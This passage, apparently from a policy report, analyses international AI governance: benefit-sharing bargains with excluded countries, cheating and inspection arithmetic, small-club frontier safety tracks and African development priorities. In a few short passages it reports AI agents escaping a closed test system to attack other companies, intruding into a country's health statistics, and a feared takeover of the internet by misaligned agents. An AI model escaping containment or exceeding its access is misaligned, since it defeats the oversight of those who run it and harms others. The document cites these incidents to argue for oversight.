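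Stauffacher (2026) proposes a bargain closer to O'Keefe's in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, which the ICT4Peace Foundation published in the month of the first Global Dialogue. He would limit binding rules to loss of control over AI and its misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. The rules would apply only to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations and that show capabilities well beyond those of earlier systems. In the same negotiation, states would commit to helping others adapt open models, setting up regional pools of computing power, and funding open models as public goods. Without these commitments, he argues, most nations will think that the countries with the technology are "pulling up the ladder behind them". He describes what each side would promise in much more detail than what would happen if one of them broke its promise.

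### When a country joins, stays out or cheats

Issue linkage can produce an agreement when each side gives up something it values less than the other side does. Suppose complying with a set of safety rules costs each of three countries $10 million and brings it a safety gain worth $13 million to country P, $4 million to Q and $1 million to R. (Other countries' compliance protects them whether or not they comply themselves.) A group of frontier states offers each of the three access to AI worth $8 million in return for complying. A country that signs and then cheats saves the cost of compliance but forgoes its own safety gain, and if inspectors catch it, it loses the full $8 million benefit.

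| Net result for the country, in $ million | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies, with no benefit on offer | +3 | −6 | −9 |
| Complies and receives the benefit | +11 | +2 | −1 |
| Signs and cheats, when inspectors catch half of cheats | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Signs and cheats, when inspectors catch four in five | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.6 |

P would have complied without any offer, so giving it benefits adds no safety. The frontier states may not know this, because P has good reason to appear reluctant. A bargain can therefore encourage governments to play down the risks it is meant to reduce.

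Linkage is meant for countries like Q, which stays out if it receives nothing and gains from complying if it receives more than $6 million. But when inspectors catch only half of cheats, Q gains $4 million by cheating and only $2 million by complying. It complies when they catch four in five. R cheats in both cases because compliance costs more than the benefit it would receive. To get R to comply, the frontier states would have to offer at least $11.25 million if inspectors catch four in five cheats, and at least $18 million if they catch half.

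In general, a country complies if the chance of detection, multiplied by the part of the benefit it would then lose, is at least as large as the cost of compliance minus its own safety gain. For Q that difference is $6 million. If Q could keep half of the benefit after being caught, it would make $4 million by cheating, even if inspectors were certain to catch it, but only $2 million by complying. O'Keefe is therefore right to worry about recipients that leave the agreement and keep the chips.

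Suppose also that Q's compliance is worth $5 million to the frontier states. They would not pay Q in cash, because Q wants at least $6 million. But access that is worth $8 million to Q might cost the frontier states only $3 million to provide, since the model already exists and serving more users is fairly cheap. Each side would then gain $2 million.

The cost of inspection comes out of that gain, so if the frontier states have to spend more than $2 million to make sure Q complies, the deal isn't worth making. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds a similar condition for two rival countries that agree to pause frontier AI. Their cooperation can last only if the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either of them gains from cooperating. The condition gets harder to meet as computing power grows, because a country that cheats can then catch up with the frozen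 frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. Even if monitoring cost half as much, cooperation in Gan's model would last only until about month 32.

Inspectors also cannot yet check some of the most important promises well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several treaty proposals and finds that they all depend on tools that "do not yet exist at governance grade", such as meters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Inspectors can much more easily check whether a country has passed a law or licensed its data centres.

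Two changes to the example matter in practice. The first is competition. If Q can already get $5 million of the $8 million from a free open-weight model, signing brings it only $3 million more. That is less than the $6 million net cost of complying, so Q, like R, would sign only to cheat. Stauffacher points out that China releases several of its leading models with open weights, and O'Keefe expected competition from Chinese aid with fewer conditions. Dennis and colleagues accept that falling prices and free models may make some benefit sharing redundant. But they calculated that moderate use of a leading model then cost about $18 a month, or roughly 17% of monthly output per person in Ethiopia.

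The second change is to replace the benefit with a threat. Suppose certified states shut out any country that refuses to sign or is caught cheating, and the lost trade would cost Q $8 million. If inspectors catch four cheats in five, Q will comply without being paid, because complying costs it $6 million on balance, while cheating would cost it $6.4 million on average and staying out would cost it $8 million. This is cheap for the frontier states, but Q ends up worse off than if the system did not exist. Dennis and colleagues describe an intermediate case in which frontier states impose new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to relax them as a "benefit". An excluded country should therefore compare any offer with what it would have had without the agreement or the new controls.

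### Benefits that are owed

Some advocates for the global South regard these benefits as a debt. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission by a coalition of civil society groups, asks governments to adopt "common but differentiated responsibilities" as a "ground norm" for AI. Under this principle, best known from the 1992 UN climate convention, all states share responsibility for a common problem, but those that did more to cause it and have more means to solve it have to do more.

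Applied to AI, the principle would make the states and companies at the frontier responsible for most of the restraint and most of the funding for capacity building. The Forum bases the principle on solidarity and on the need to make up for "extractivism", its term for an AI economy that takes data, labour and knowledge from poorer countries without a fair return. It calls for international public funding for a network of AI research centres in the global South, and for binding standards to replace voluntary safety commitments. The Forum therefore supports both halves of the bargain, but its reasoning does not make either conditional on the other.

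*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reaches a related conclusion through moral philosophy. It argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because people all over the world contribute to it, including the miners who dig up its minerals and the teachers who add to the stock of knowledge. Inventors may deserve a larger share but not an exclusive one. The paper also mentions, but does not develop, another possible ground, which is that developers may owe compensation to the people they expose to risk. Compensation is the most awkward ground for a bargain, because a developer that owes Barbados money for endangering it owes that money whether or not Barbados signs anything, and it seems unfair to ask the victim for concessions in return.

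A supporter of the bargain can accept all of this and still doubt that the money will come. Only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023, as Dennis and colleagues note, although the target is decades old. A moral claim also leaves open who should pay, how much and when. A negotiation has to settle these points, and it gives the payers their own reason to deliver.

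The climate convention suggests that the principle and the bargain are more compatible than they look. Under its terms, how far developing countries carry out their commitments depends on whether rich countries provide finance and technology, so the condition favours the poorer countries. An AI agreement could copy this by making an excluded country's duties begin, or grow, only as the promised support arrived. The country would not have to earn the support first.

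### What a country without frontier AI can sell

Most excluded countries could not train a frontier model if they wanted to, so they would give up nothing by promising not to train a dangerous one, and the promise would be worth little to anyone else. Under Stauffacher's threshold, almost none of the signatories would have a system that the binding rules covered. They would contribute mainly their consent. A frontier state that wants its rules to look legitimate may value that consent, but probably not enough to pay for regional computing centres.

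Governments without a frontier AI industry can offer to license data centres, report incidents, stop smugglers from re-exporting chips, and refuse to buy from uncertified developers. Dennis and colleagues mention help with enforcing export controls as something frontier states might want from such partnerships. A commitment to future restraint may also be valuable, because capabilities spread. A government with no frontier companies lobbying against the rules may agree to them now in return for fewer benefits than it would want in five years' time. However, it may change its mind once the rules begin to restrict a real company.

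Countries that can develop the most advanced AI may want more than a share of its benefits in return for restraint. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, distinguishes benefit sharing from "power-sharing", which changes the balance of power between giver and recipient. Benefit sharing includes monitored access to a model, while power-sharing includes unmonitored access to the most powerful models. The essay suggests that ordinary benefits might not be enough to persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. The United States would then have to offer some power-sharing, which is what it least wants to give.

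A bargain therefore works best with countries that could build or host dangerous AI but are not yet leaders. Dennis and colleagues named France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates in early 2025 as places where companies were pursuing frontier capabilities. If frontier states paid for restraint according to how much they valued it, most of the money would go to countries like these, none of which is poor, and the AI divide between rich and poor countries might widen. An agreement could pay according to need instead, but then most of its budget would no longer go towards safety.

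A smaller club would have the same difficulty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) warns that clubs of technologically advanced states risk creating or deepening a global hierarchy, a criticism also made of the nuclear regime.

### Whether the leaders would keep paying

Under many versions of the bargain, an excluded country gives something up now and receives its share later, after frontier AI has made the leading countries rich. By then, those countries may no longer need its cooperation. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that if other governments believe the United States will one day be able to break its commitments with almost no consequences, they may reject even deals that would benefit them.

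The essay lists several remedies. The parties can proceed in small steps that each of them can reverse, ratify a treaty, let an international body check that the benefits arrive, and agree on penalties in advance. They can also place something valuable in escrow, where a third party holds it and hands it over if the promise fails. These measures are sensible between states of roughly normal strength, but the essay concedes that they may stop working when a leader is so far ahead that no penalty would hurt it. The essay has no solution for that case.

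Another approach is to get companies to commit before anyone knows which of them will profit most from AI. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies pledge a share of their future profits, with the share rising as those profits grow relative to the world economy. A company that makes ordinary profits would owe little or nothing, so signing early costs little. The difficulty is holding a company to its pledge once the pledge becomes a real constraint. OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns, and the excess was to go to a non-profit organisation. Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it planned to move away from this model to attract investment.

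Stauffacher draws a more practical lesson from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which much of the global South regards as having under-delivered on its promise of peaceful technology. The lesson is that access has to be "real, funded, and early". Early delivery is probably the best protection for excluded countries, because they would keep what they had gained from computing power even if the promise were later broken. It is worse for the frontier states, which would have less left to withhold if a country broke its safety commitments. Yearly instalments would share this risk more evenly, because each year's access would follow a year of compliance and neither side would ever have delivered much more than the other. Instalments would work for model access and running costs, but not for a share in a windfall that may arrive all at once.

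### Access that the supplier can withdraw

A supplier that can cut off a country for breaking safety rules can also cut it off in a dispute over trade or a UN vote. Dennis and colleagues warn that once a country's public services depend on the supplier's model, this could happen even if the original agreement was fair.

The terms of access can also change without any dispute between countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided countries into tiers for buying advanced AI chips, and by May the Trump administration was preparing to replace it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised keeping some version of the tiers and using chips "as leverage to cut smart deals with geopolitical swing states". That may be good advice for Washington, but other governments would hesitate to build a health service that depends on access whose terms could change again.

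*Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) asks the G7 for "enforceable guarantees" of safe and durable access to computing power, data, models and platforms. A complete guarantee would solve the recipients' problem but undermine the bargain, because in the worked example Q complies only if it would lose the benefit by cheating. The parties could instead agree on who may withdraw access and on what grounds. Before access is withdrawn, an independent panel might have to find that a country had committed one of a short list of breaches, and the country might then get a year to remedy it. A supplier would still be physically able to cut off access without the panel's consent, but it would be openly breaking the agreement, and its other customers would notice.

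The parties could also split the benefits in two. Every country would get a basic package that nobody could withdraw, including connectivity, an open-weight model good enough for essential services, and simple tools for health and farming. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately on digital infrastructure and narrow applications of this kind, because the risks are low. Only access to the newest models and large amounts of computing power would depend on compliance. This would partly satisfy the claim that benefits are owed, and it would limit what a supplier could threaten to withhold.

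The basic package would not make the bargain cheaper. Q would receive it whether or not it signed, so it would not affect Q's decision. With inspectors who catch four cheats in five, the conditional part would still have to be worth at least $7.5 million to deter Q from cheating. The basic package would be an extra cost, and frontier states that cared only about their own safety would need some other reason to pay for it.

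## The case for a separate safety track among the frontier powers

Frontier states gain little from paying for restraint in countries that could not build dangerous AI anyway. Some of the people who worry most about frontier AI would therefore begin with the firms and governments that can build it. They are most concerned about the gravest of the risks that only a few actors can create, such as a developer losing control of AI that helps to build its own successors. They can support capacity building and still think that an agreement on these risks shouldn't wait for it.

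Events in the summer of 2026 made the idea more urgent. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a closed test system, got onto the internet and attacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Seven weeks earlier, Anthropic had become the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The headline's dilemma is that every lab may prefer a general slowdown to a race, but each does best if it carries on while the others slow down.

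### Why fewer parties might agree sooner

Anthropic also said that a meaningful slowdown would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", each able to verify that the others had stopped, according to a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. These conditions are hard to meet, but most countries have no such lab and so would not need to take part. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, similarly wants American safety requirements to cover only a "handful" of labs, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

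Frontier risks may also develop faster than the UN's Global Dialogue is scheduled to address them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The Global Dialogue first met in July 2026 and will meet again in May 2027, and its mandate so far extends only to that second meeting, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

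Small groups can also handle secrets more safely. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the US government has classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in biological and nuclear defence that no company can replicate. A good test of whether a model helps people make a pathogen may contain dangerous information. Two governments with vetted staff could exchange such a test, but they would be reluctant to send it to every UN member.

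A rough calculation shows how much the number of governments could matter. Suppose each has a 95% chance of accepting a draft agreement and a 1% chance of leaking its secret annex, independently of the others.

| Governments | Chance that all accept | Chance that none leaks | Pairs that might have to inspect each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 98% | 1 |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 45 |
| 193 | 0.005% | 14% | 18,528 |

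The table exaggerates the advantage because a large assembly can decide by majority, and any two countries without frontier developers have little to inspect. The table also treats all governments as equally willing, when the United States and China may be the hardest pair to bring together. If each independently had a 40% chance of accepting, both would accept 16% of the time, and leaving out the other 191 countries would not improve those odds.

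A wide agenda also lets governments trade safety terms for other benefits. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A delegate instructed to secure computing power may give up a testing rule to get it. After the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Anthropic asked for "greater focus and urgency" on several topics, including AI's risks, but it didn't ask for a smaller meeting.

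### Allies first or rivals first

Supporters of narrow agreements disagree about which small group should act first. In the first of Amodei's three steps, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps need not follow strictly in that order.

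The preference for democracies has a strategic reason. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies hold a large lead in computing power and that whoever leads can shape the rules. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* favors a similar group of countries for technical work, supporting cooperation among safety institutes so that "democracies and like-minded nations" can share evaluations and good practice.

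Others want the United States and China to talk now. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to use their September AI dialogue to find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share research. That month, around a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The measure is modest, but the two countries could use it without settling who should lead in AI. Other governments would learn of an incident only if one of the two told them.

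A deal to slow down would be much harder. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". But if both countries slow down equally, the leader stays ahead, and chip controls may widen the gap. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. The alternative is an inducement, perhaps the power-sharing that Washington least wants to offer. Either way, a separate safety track would still involve a bargain linking safety to other issues, even with development off the agenda.

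### What the developers proposed in 2026

On July 28, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It initially had 1,134 signatories, all of whom worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Amodei was one of them. By the next day, the total had passed 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Willison (2026) soon put it at 1,324.

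The open letter's signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Other governments would presumably join through the international effort, but Washington would have to start it. OpenAI's endorsement, reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also looked forward to work led by the US government "alongside other labs and the open-source community".

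In November Amodei outlined five elements of an American law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds better AI, and broader pacing of frontier development. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Foreign governments would have no vote on an American law, but their citizens could benefit from it. For example, a bank in Barbados would be safer if an evaluator in San Francisco noticed that an agent tends to break into other people's systems and the developer fixed the problem.

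In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) can surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes how this would work. Laboratories would agree on a series of thresholds and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

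OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p₁*, *p₂*, … *pₙ* to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *pᵢ*). A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. To compare laboratories fairly, someone would have to test all their models on the same text, divided into the same units, and make sure no developer had trained on it.

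OpenAI's post does not name that tester. As Constantin points out, it also does not set the first limit or a penalty for exceeding it. The post leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. If "society" includes people outside the United States, they will need a way to take part in that decision, and an agreement among laboratories does not give them one.

The White House has a narrow track of its own. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord in late September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei was more favorable, crediting the accord with advocating steps similar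 to his embedded evaluators.

The letter, the accord and both developers' plans appeared within about four months, which supports the claim that small groups move quickly. They are weaker evidence that small groups accept binding rules, because the accord is voluntary and the plans for legislation and capability limits are still proposals. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". A company that pauses alone has a good reason to want common rules, but its competitors have a reason to delay them.

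### The safety institutes and their changes of name

The best-established narrow effort is a technical one, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Public bodies from ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Governing AI*, an opinion article in the Pakistani newspaper The News, objects that the membership came almost entirely from the global North. Kenya was the only African member, and no member was from Latin America.

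The network fits the small-group argument poorly. China, which has several leading developers, is not a member, and most of the members have no frontier developer, so the network could not settle a few-actor risk even if its members agreed on everything. It develops common methods for testing advanced models, including joint tests in several languages. This work helps a narrow agreement because a limit is easier to enforce when both sides accept the same test. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* supports this kind of effort as a way for national and international institutions to trust one another's results.

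Kenyan officials can help decide how to test a model and gain experience by doing so, but they cannot stop an American company from releasing one.

Two of the most important institutes changed course within months of the launch. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, saying it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Department of Commerce turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new centre would still test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the department also told it to assess the AI of foreign adversaries and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The network also dropped "safety" from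 its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

A supporter of a narrow track might welcome the British change, which dropped some ordinary harms to concentrate on grave ones, though people who care more about discrimination lost something. The American change affected whose interests the institute serves, and an official who has to protect domestic companies from foreign rules is poorly placed to negotiate such rules. National politics was enough to produce both changes, without excluded countries diluting the agenda.

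The American centre has kept working. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, adding to its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June, however, an executive order set up a separate voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave the centre's parent agency only a consulting role. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether the new arrangement will connect to the centre's evaluations. A foreign institute that built its methods around those evaluations might now be working with the wrong office.

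### What a small group leaves out

Members of a club have little reason to deal with harms that fall on outsiders. American and Chinese officials might agree on tests for biological weapons and never mention fraud in Swahili. The usual reply is that other forums can deal with fraud, but some companies want those forums to be weak. CCIA, a technology trade association, told the UN that the Global Dialogue should work "without seeking to establish binding frameworks or negotiated outcomes". CCIA did not argue for a small safety club, but if governments followed its advice, only non-binding talks would cover the harms that such a club left out.

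Even a club that deals only with grave risks has to choose whom to protect first. Lehane notes that Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described a "defenders window", a limited period in which frontier AI can help defenders repair critical systems before powerful attack tools become widespread. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software. If only club members can use such a model during the window, they will repair their own systems first. Other countries would still benefit from repairs to software that everyone uses, but nobody would be using the model to check software that only they use, such as their tax offices' own code.

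Outsiders may also reject the club's rules later, or join another club. The Decoder article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* criticized Amodei's June 2026 essay for treating cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that wall themselves off from autocracies. China is building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it by late July. Rules agreed only among democracies could therefore face a competing set, and excluded countries might choose between them based on which side offered more.

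Banking regulation provides some support for the case for small groups. The Basel Committee, which central bankers from a group of rich countries set up in 1974, published rules on bank capital in 1988 that more than 100 countries eventually applied. It did not admit Brazil, China and India until 2009. Countries outside a small group can therefore come to accept its rules, at least where they want access to its members' markets. But banks in countries outside the committee had to follow rules that their supervisors had not helped to write, which is close to what Mottley objects to in AI.

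Open-weight models create a more practical problem, because they increase the number of people who can cause harm. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to "increasingly approach today's frontier and become broadly available". Yet he does not want frontier safety policy to become "open-weights policy by another name", since most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response. His position is consistent if the law is meant to cover only a few large developers, but such a law leaves a growing part of the risk for others to address.

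A slowdown can make this problem arrive sooner. Suppose frontier models and the best open-weight models both improve by one unit a month, with the open-weight models eight units behind. If the frontier developers agree to halve their pace and the others do not, the gap shrinks by half a unit a month and closes after 16 months. The agreement then covers only some of the developers at the frontier. Supporters can reply that followers learn partly from the leaders' models, so a slower frontier would slow them too. If the followers dropped to three-quarters of a unit a month, the gap would last 32 months. A small group may gain time this way, but it has to use some of that time to bring others into the agreement.

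### Starting small and letting others in

Under a sequenced approach, a few states and firms would agree first and admit others later. Amodei's steps from one company to democracies to rival states follow this pattern, though they mainly add countries that matter to the AI race. Lehane says industry standards "must ultimately also extend beyond national borders" and argues that the United States needs credible standards at home to lead abroad. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols, also with the United States in the lead.

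In July, Altman had proposed a US-led forum that would set safety standards, analyse risks impartially and make the technology available to countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He hoped it could govern the laboratories and prevent any single country from dominating AI. Offering the technology in return for joining reintroduces the bargain. The proposal also leaves open whether newcomers could change the rules or only accept them.

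The five-country example shows why existing members should want to admit others. Suppose A and B, the two countries with frontier developers, both raise their safeguards to 9, which brings common safety against a few-actor risk to 9. If C later gains a frontier developer while its safeguards are still at 6, common safety falls to 6, and A and B can't restore it by any agreement between themselves. Raising C's safeguards to 9 would cost $30 million, at $10 million a point. C would gain only $12 million from the extra safety, so it would need at least $18 million in help. A and B would gain $24 million between them, enough to cover that. Without the money, C might decline an invitation to join, even though all three countries would be better off with C inside.

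Outsiders would believe in such a sequence only if the founders committed to it at the start. The founders could publish the conditions of entry and automatically admit any country that met them, so that no existing member could keep out a rival or demand an unrelated favour. Entry should depend on safeguards and on letting inspectors check them, because reserving seats for countries with frontier developers would reward governments for joining the race. The founders could also agree in advance on what would open membership to others, such as a developer in another country coming within a set distance of the frontier on an agreed test.

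Most excluded countries would never qualify if membership depended on developing frontier AI, and they need some involvement before then. Incident warnings are the easiest thing to share. The United States and China could pass on reports from their hotline to any government whose systems an AI agent had attacked, with the most dangerous technical details removed. Countries could also send observers to meetings and have a right to put a harm on the agenda. Australia would have benefited from both in September, when a foreign company's agent got into its health statistics.

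Newcomers should have a vote when members revise the rules. This would slow the club down somewhat, and its speed was the reason for having it. One solution is to let the founders adopt urgent measures on their own, with each measure lapsing after, say, two years unless the enlarged membership renews it. The founders could still act within weeks if an agent escaped, and a country that joined later would not remain bound by rules it had never had a chance to change.

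## The case for putting development and adoption first

A government may not want to join a safety club even if the founders invite it. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI". *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), a study by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, reports that about half the people in Sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity. A ministry there may have only a few people who understand AI, and it has to choose between sending them to talks on frontier models and having them work on tools for farms and clinics.

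The US government also puts growth and adoption first, but its argument is independent of the one developing countries make. Developing countries fear missing the benefits of AI, while the United States already has most of the leading developers and wants other countries to use their products.

### Why a developing country might start with adoption

In a country without a frontier developer, one more official can do little about risks that depend on the decisions of a few companies abroad. The same official might bring a crop-advice service to thousands of farmers. This argument holds even if frontier risks are large, as long as the country has little influence over them. Its weakness is that if every such country reasons this way, the frontier powers will write the rules alone.

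*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, finds that development-first governments accept that AI carries risks but object when frontier safety and expensive compliance dominate the agenda, because they prioritize services such as early warnings for farmers, public health and schooling. Cai and Guan also warn that countries with large farm sectors and weak public services could hold back their own innovators by adopting strict European-style rules too early.

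Safety rules can act as barriers to entry because much of the cost of complying with them is fixed. A $500,000 audit equals 0.05% of yearly sales for a firm that sells $1 billion, but half of yearly sales for a start-up that sells $1 million. Most firms in poorer countries are closer in size to the start-up.

The policy researcher Danish (2026) writes in *AI and the Global South* that governments moving too quickly take on risks they may not understand, while those moving too slowly may stifle innovation and get left behind. The paper, written for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, recommends a flexible mix of general rules, industry-specific rules and supervised trials. Brazil's data protection authority, for example, set up a pilot in 2023 in which companies could test AI in a controlled setting. Putting development first in this way still leaves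 plenty of room for safeguards.

### Four kinds of country

Cai and Guan sort developing countries by what they are able to do and what they want from AI governance.

| Type | Main examples | Usual approach |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most African Union members | Treat AI governance as part of development policy |
| Rule-balancing | Southeast Asian countries | Agree on flexible regional guidelines |
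| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Build their own capabilities and rules |
| External-embedding | Pacific island and Caribbean states | Adapt outside rules and work through regional bodies |

Countries differ greatly in their resources. Rwanda has about three data centres and 32% of its people are online, while India has 296 data centres and almost everyone in the Emirates is online. Governments ranked capacity building first in the UN's consultation, but the term might mean rural internet access to a Rwandan official and a bigger supercomputer to an Emirati one. A compliance rule that overwhelms a regulator in one of these countries might be routine in another.

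Cai and Guan acknowledge that the types are rough. Barbados belongs to the group with the least capacity, yet its prime minister has argued forcefully for a say in the rules. Their report was written for the 2026 World AI Conference in China and describes Chinese initiatives favourably, so its advice calls for more caution than its country data, which come mostly from international indexes.

### What the growth estimates assume

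The widely repeated estimate that AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years comes from the IMF study's high-adoption scenario. Under current conditions, the study estimates a gain of 0.4%, half from higher productivity and half from the investment that would follow. An IMF article on the research, republished by IPS (2026), gives a gain of only 0.2% of GDP and calls it "little more than a rounding error".

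To estimate how much AI raises productivity, Schindler and colleagues multiply three numbers for each sector: the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of firms that adopt it, and the cost saving on each task. They then add up the results, weighted by sector size. In a sector where AI affects 20% of tasks, 10% of firms use it and it saves 30% of the cost, productivity rises by 0.6%. If no firm has the electricity to run AI, the gain is zero, however good the model. The regional figure is low mainly because AI so far barely affects the work in more than three-quarters of jobs.

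| Source of the ten-year gain | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Productivity under current conditions | 0.2 |
| Use of AI in more kinds of work | 0.3 |
| Faster adoption | 0.8 |
| Higher productivity in farming | 0.8 |
| Extra investment | 1.9 |
| Total effect on GDP | 4.0 |

Almost all of the 4% therefore depends on improvements that have not happened yet. Schindler and colleagues make the scenario conditional on better power supplies, cheaper connections, more skills and credible regulation. In the region, 78% of firms report regular power cuts, which cost them an average of 8.4% of yearly sales. Danish cites an estimate that closing the global digital divide by 2030 would cost $2.6 trillion to $2.8 trillion.

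According to Dunya News, the World Bank has claimed that AI could bring developing countries a century's worth of development within a decade if they close their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. An economy that grows by 2% a year for a century ends up seven times as large, whereas the IMF's best case adds about 0.4% a year for ten years. The IMF figure is easier to check but may be too low, because its measures of which jobs AI affects date from 2021 and 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then.

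Some early results are impressive. Schindler and colleagues report that farmers who received AI advice by text message had 16.6% higher yields and 23% higher farm incomes than a matched group without it. In Nigerian secondary schools, six weeks of tutoring with a chatbot produced learning gains equal to roughly two years of schooling. Kenyan clinics that used AI support made 16% fewer diagnostic errors across nearly 40,000 visits. A pilot with good support may do better than a national programme, so these results cannot be applied directly to whole economies.

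All three tools run on existing models, so these results give governments a strong reason to invest in adoption but only a weak reason to oppose limits on the next generation of frontier models.

### Safety in African AI strategies

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied how African governments present AI. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and other statements that ten countries and the African Union issued from 2023 to 2026, along with the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union. They read each document in full and rated it by hand, because the sample was too small and varied for automated text analysis. They rated the strategies on overall tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and how specific the plans were about institutions and enforcement.

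All fourteen strategies put a high emphasis on development. Attention to safety varied much more:

- high in Morocco and Nigeria
- medium-high in Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and the African Union
- medium in South Africa
- low in Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia

In the speeches and statements, Iluobe and Selvan found four "development champions" that said little about risk (Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda and Zambia), three "strategic balancers" and four "governance advocates".

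The documents that did discuss safety mostly covered what Iluobe and Selvan call proximate risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms, privacy breaches and lost jobs. They said little about structural risks, which include the concentration of power in a few companies or states, the weakening of democratic control, and advanced AI that pursues goals contrary to human welfare.

Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments give comparatively little attention to safety. But they rated half of the strategies medium-high or high on safety, so the neglect mainly concerns frontier and other long-term risks. Morocco and Nigeria scored high on both development and safety, which shows that a government can take both seriously in one strategy.

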